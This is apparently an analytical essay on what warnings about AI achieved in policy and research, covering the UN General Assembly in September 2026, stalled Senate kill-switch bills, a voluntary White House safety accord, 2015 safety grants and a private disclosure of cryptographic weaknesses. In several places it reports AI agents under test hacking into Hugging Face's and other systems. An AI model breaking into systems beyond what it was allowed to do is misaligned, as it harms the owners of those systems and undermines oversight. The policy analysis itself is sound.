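World leaders discussed AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

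Guterres's phrase resembles the title of the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, so the letter may have influenced at least his wording. But the panel's warning came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Delangue was at the Security Council as the head of a company that an AI had hacked, which probably got more attention than another signature would have.

None of this provided staff, money or powers. Aguirre wanted governments to introduce licences and criminal liability for executives, and to halt AI that improves itself. The red-lines appeal of September 2025 is a clearer test of the warnings' effect because it set a deadline, the end of 2026. In early December governments were far from an agreement.

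### Nineteen days in Congress

Journalists covered the American response to the warnings of September 2026 almost daily. Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, and Coxon left Anthropic two days later. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote on 15 September that the warnings had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals". These included a requirement that AI companies build a human-operated "kill switch" into their systems and a broad regulatory bill called the Frontier Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also asked for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems, which they had first proposed a year earlier. In their letter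 to congressional leaders, however, they based their case on hacking by AI agents, which they wrote had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

The momentum did not last, and on 16 September Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy told them that passing a broader AI bill before then "would be impossible", so he tried a narrow one that would leave the kill switch under company control. He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but the attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

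Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the main talks between Republicans and Democrats had stalled by 29 September. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill on AI risk and security. Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a single objection is enough to defeat a request for unanimous consent. Such a defeat therefore doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill.

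The warnings had not persuaded the people who controlled the agenda. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told those who wanted a slowdown that "we can't pause" because China would not.

Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act came closest to what the warnings had demanded. It would put into law the prohibition that Hinton, Bengio and others had called for in October 2025, and would also pause the development of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect this bill, or those from Hawley and Kennedy, to advance.

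### The White House accord

On the day the Senate talks stalled, Trump announced a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by independent board members. They also promised to work to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

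The accord partly meets the request for independent evaluators that more than 100 experts made eleven days earlier, but it does not mention the deep access or protection from retaliation they wanted. Its promise about hacking corresponds more closely to the summer's incidents than to any letter.

Officials had other reasons to act. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions the hacking incidents, local opposition to data centres and the approaching elections. In a September poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. Public pressure may have led to the agreement, and the companies' close relationship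 with the president may help explain why it was voluntary.

People who signed or supported the accord disagreed about what it achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would continue to let the industry regulate itself.

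The original pact had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

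Trump also set up a task force on AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. It is commissioning a report on AI risk and building a system for companies to report hacks and other failures early. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. Without a legal penalty, they depend mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the president.

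Outsiders also have trouble checking how the government uses its access to new models. In September 2026, the American advocacy group ARI and its allies asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing the most advanced models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They argued that members of Congress would need the framework to turn the reviews into law.

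### An election and a proposed limit

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few votes outside some local races, so the election is poor evidence that the warnings moved voters. But candidates backed by the AI industry's campaign groups did badly, and strong AI legislation became much more likely. Before the election, Representative Ted Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan AI committee if the Democrats won the House. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

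On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The proposed measure was perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

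This is close to the July letter's request for tools to slow everyone at once, and several of the same people were involved. The proposal is voluntary, has no agreed text, and has not been adopted by any government. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the company's figures and offering to work together. But he argued that developers could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, whose effects the measure doesn't capture. If he is right, a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

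OpenAI and Anthropic now largely agree that a limit might be needed but disagree about how to measure it. Regulators would have to solve the same problem before they could punish anyone for exceeding a compulsory limit.

### Why reports are easier to win than limits

The table applies the three questions to the main cases. The answers are rough judgements.

| Case | Officials cited a warning | Match with its demands | Other likely causes | Outcome |
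|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Some European legislators | None | None needed | No pause |
| British summit and institute, 2023 | Yes | Fairly close | Earlier taskforce, ChatGPT | Staff and money |
| US executive order, 2023 | Not prominently | Partial | Earlier plans, ChatGPT | Binding reports, revoked in 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Its supporters did | Close | Not applicable | Vetoed |
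| SB 53, 2025 | Indirectly, through expert advice | Partial | Veto of SB 1047, company support | Binding reports |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Partial | ChatGPT, earlier drafts | Binding duties |
| UN speeches, 2026 | To some extent | Mostly verbal | Hacking incidents | Declarations |
| White House accord, 2026 | Not prominently | Partial | Incidents, data centres, elections | Voluntary audits |
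| Superintelligence ban, 2026 | Its supporters did | Close | Hacking incidents | Bill only |

Direct advice from experts has the best record of shaping law. In California and Brussels, experts wrote recommendations or a code that shaped what companies must now do. Warnings also added support for plans that officials already had, as with Britain's taskforce and the bills in Congress. Warnings could put AI on the agenda, but that did not ensure progress. In September 2026, talks were reported to have stalled just 19 days after the report of a promising bill. There is little sign that warnings influenced governments by first changing voters' minds. Concern about extinction was not rising when governments acted in 2023, and in 2026 it rose during the same months as the incidents, which makes it hard to attribute the rise to the warnings.

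In these cases, warnings led to institutions and reporting duties more often than to restrictions, partly because scientists often asked for institutions and reports. But when they also asked for restrictions, as in the pause letter and the 2024 paper, governments mostly adopted the milder requests. A legislator who doubts that AI will become dangerous can still vote for incident reports, because they would show whether the doubt was justified. Companies also fight reporting duties less than restrictions. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53. Bessent's objection about China has little force against a reporting duty, which barely slows anyone down. A prime minister can create an institute quickly, while a lasting ban needs a legislature and probably the cooperation of other countries.

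The repeal of Biden's order showed that even reporting duties are not secure. The harshest American restriction so far, the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, lasted about two weeks and came after a model had shown unusual skill at cyberattacks. This suggests that officials restrict AI when they can point to a particular system, and seldom because of a forecast. The warnings may still have affected which measures officials chose after the incidents, since scientists had already spent years asking for outside auditors and incident reports.

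## What the warnings changed in research

Scientists who ask for research need to persuade far fewer people than scientists who ask for a law, because a donor can start a new line of research without a vote. The clearest example is the open letter of January 2015, which its organisers published with a list of research topics. Elon Musk offered money the same month, and a second funder later reviewed the results.

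### The 2015 grants

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, present the topics as examples, and say the list is far from complete. The call for grant applications, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, asked economists how a society with few jobs could flourish, and lawyers how to handle liability for autonomous systems. It gave computer scientists four problems:

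- verification: proving that a system meets its specification
- validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted
- security: preventing outsiders from manipulating a system
- control: letting people stay in charge of a system once it is running

Musk promised $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying that he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers" who thought safety was important. Decision-makers rarely name the warning behind a decision. But Musk was already worried about AI and had signed the letter. He also announced the gift just after the institute held a conference on AI's future in Puerto Rico, so the conference may have influenced him as much as the letter did.

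Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 received a total of $6.5 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The institute expected to spend about half the total on computer science and a fifth on policy, with the rest split between education and a group of subjects including law and economics.

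The amounts varied widely. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million for an AI policy centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and $69,000 for an event on AI and jobs organised by Moshe Vardi, who later signed the 2023 pause letter. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that AI Impacts got $49,310, which helped pay for one part-time researcher.

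Some of the projects produced ideas that researchers still use. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley published a paper on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", in which a person and a robot work towards the same goal but only the person knows the goal. The robot has to work it out by watching the person, so it has a reason to pay attention to what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed "logical induction", a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University studied how an AI system could notice that it was in a situation its designers had never considered, and act cautiously or ask for help.

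Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after the projects had run for a year and a half. By then the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Daniel Dewey, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. These grantees might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant.

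Dewey had helped to run the programme and had co-written the list of priorities, so he was not an independent judge. He also had little confidence in his ratings, because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. But he had a reason to praise the programme, which makes his admission that some of the work would have happened anyway more credible.

The letter also helped prompt an official at the US National Science Foundation to contact Russell, who then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for research. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over public research agencies than it had thought.

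The programme was less successful at anticipating which kind of AI would matter. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, was somewhat under-represented among its projects. Open Philanthropy suggests that small budgets and a demanding application process may have led some strong applicants to withdraw.

### How much safety research there is now

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. There were 2,328 safety papers over the whole period. A language model classified every accepted paper from its title and abstract, so part of the increase could come from authors who have learned to mention safety in their abstracts.

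Safety is much less prominent in AI research as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers far more articles and defines safety very broadly, but finds that safety is only a small fraction of AI research in both the United States and China.

Staff counts are rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The author made an informed guess for each organisation based on its website and LinkedIn page. Commenters thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and one suggested that the total could be 50% to 100% higher. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate of several thousand people from the careers organisation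 80,000 Hours. That estimate includes more researchers at universities and AI companies.

The field is small even by the higher figures. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or roughly 78% a year. The number of technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year.

Donors gave between $110 million and $130 million for AI safety in 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary compilation. That is at least 17 times the first round of grants in 2015, although that round came from a single programme and the 2024 figure covers all donors. It excludes spending by companies and governments, which is harder to count because a company may use the same engineers and computers for safety work and for its products.

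### Why the field grew

The 2015 letter was probably not the main cause of this growth, because the field did not expand quickly in the years that followed. Safety papers were only 0.3% of the conference total in 2019, and staff numbers grew slowly until about 2020. Technical organisations then began to grow much faster, about three years before the pause letter and the extinction statement. Policy and advocacy groups began to grow faster around 2023, which fits the timing of those two warnings but fits the arrival of ChatGPT just as well.

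The subjects people study suggest that capable models were a major cause. The largest named categories of technical work in 2025 were the safety of large language models and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers in 2015 had no language models this capable to examine, whereas a student can now download one and test an idea in an afternoon. Companies that sell chatbots also need to stop them from inventing facts or explaining how to make weapons, so they would have paid for much of this work even if nobody had warned about extinction.

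The effects of philanthropy are harder to separate from those of the warnings because the warnings persuaded some donors. Musk cited the researchers' letter, and Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after the letter appeared. These donors funded research on the loss of control over AI when companies had little commercial reason to fund it. The warnings therefore probably explain much of why the field existed early on and why it took an interest in very advanced AI, while capable models and company hiring better explain its present size.

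### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Critics say warnings about AI helped start the race they were meant to prevent, as the letter to Roosevelt may have done. The founders of the leading AI companies have provided some of the evidence.

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Musk to say that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men and several others announced OpenAI in December. Within the same year, Musk paid for research on AI safety and helped found a company that would build advanced AI, in both cases because he was worried about the danger.

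In 2023 Altman went further, writing that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, so the 2015 email is better evidence. But it is also imperfect evidence, because Altman wanted Musk's support and knew that Musk feared Google's lead in AI.

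Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said a major reason it exists is its belief that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced models, which are very expensive to build. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had advised Open Philanthropy in 2015 and sat on the panel that reviewed applications for the safety grants.

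Safety research has also made AI more useful. Paul Christiano, one of the 2015 grantees, proposed to study systems guided by what a human supervisor would have done. In 2017 he led a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI with people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano wanted AI to follow people's intentions, which also makes a chatbot a much better product.

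There is a good case that companies would have built advanced AI anyway. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a few months before Hawking and his colleagues published their article. In 2017, Google researchers trying to improve machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Altman also assumed in his email that somebody would build advanced AI whatever he did. It is less clear that companies would have built it as soon. Google had its own chatbots before ChatGPT but was slow to release them to the public, and it moved much faster once ChatGPT succeeded.

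The claim that the warnings sped up AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic would not have existed without them, and that other companies would have advanced more slowly without those two. The founders' statements support the first assumption fairly well for both companies, although people who build a dangerous technology have an obvious reason to say they do it for safety. The second assumption rests on guesses about what Google and others would have done. The most influential arguments were also older than the famous open letters, and reached the founders through books, blogs and private conversations. The evidence suggests that warnings helped determine who built advanced AI and probably led some products to appear sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

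### A private warning about encryption

Researchers who find a specific danger can also report it privately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Anthropic had previously been open about this kind of work. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

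The later findings were more sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the private conversations with the government began in the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

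VandeHei reports that the government asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *The New York Times* reported that the request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The agency wanted a small team to do any further research in close coordination with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). By 8 December the agency was disputing such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

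In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that codes become trustworthy by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and that discoveries in mathematics will not stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

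Two companies found weaknesses independently, and a third could do the same, which supports her second point. But the NSA was reportedly worried partly about theft, and VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and build on it. A pause cannot stop a foreign laboratory from making its own discovery, but it leaves less to steal. It might gain some time if foreign laboratories are well behind, but very little if they are close.

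In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had also warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In September, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI might undermine the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption, which protects messages and web browsing.

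The private warning had two advantages over these public ones. The companies could show officials evidence that would have been dangerous to publish, and the officials could do something specific about it. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

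That remedy was available only because people had planned ahead. The US standards agency, NIST, expected quantum computers to break existing encryption one day, so it began looking for new methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Those preparations turned out to help against a different danger. Officials who received a private warning about superintelligence would have no comparable replacement to recommend.

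Private warnings are also much harder for outsiders to check. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without explaining why it keeps these interventions quiet, and he likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Secrecy could not last in this case, because thousands of organisations have to replace their own encryption and someone had to tell them. Rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were already spreading online, and a week of warnings had unsettled cryptocurrency markets.
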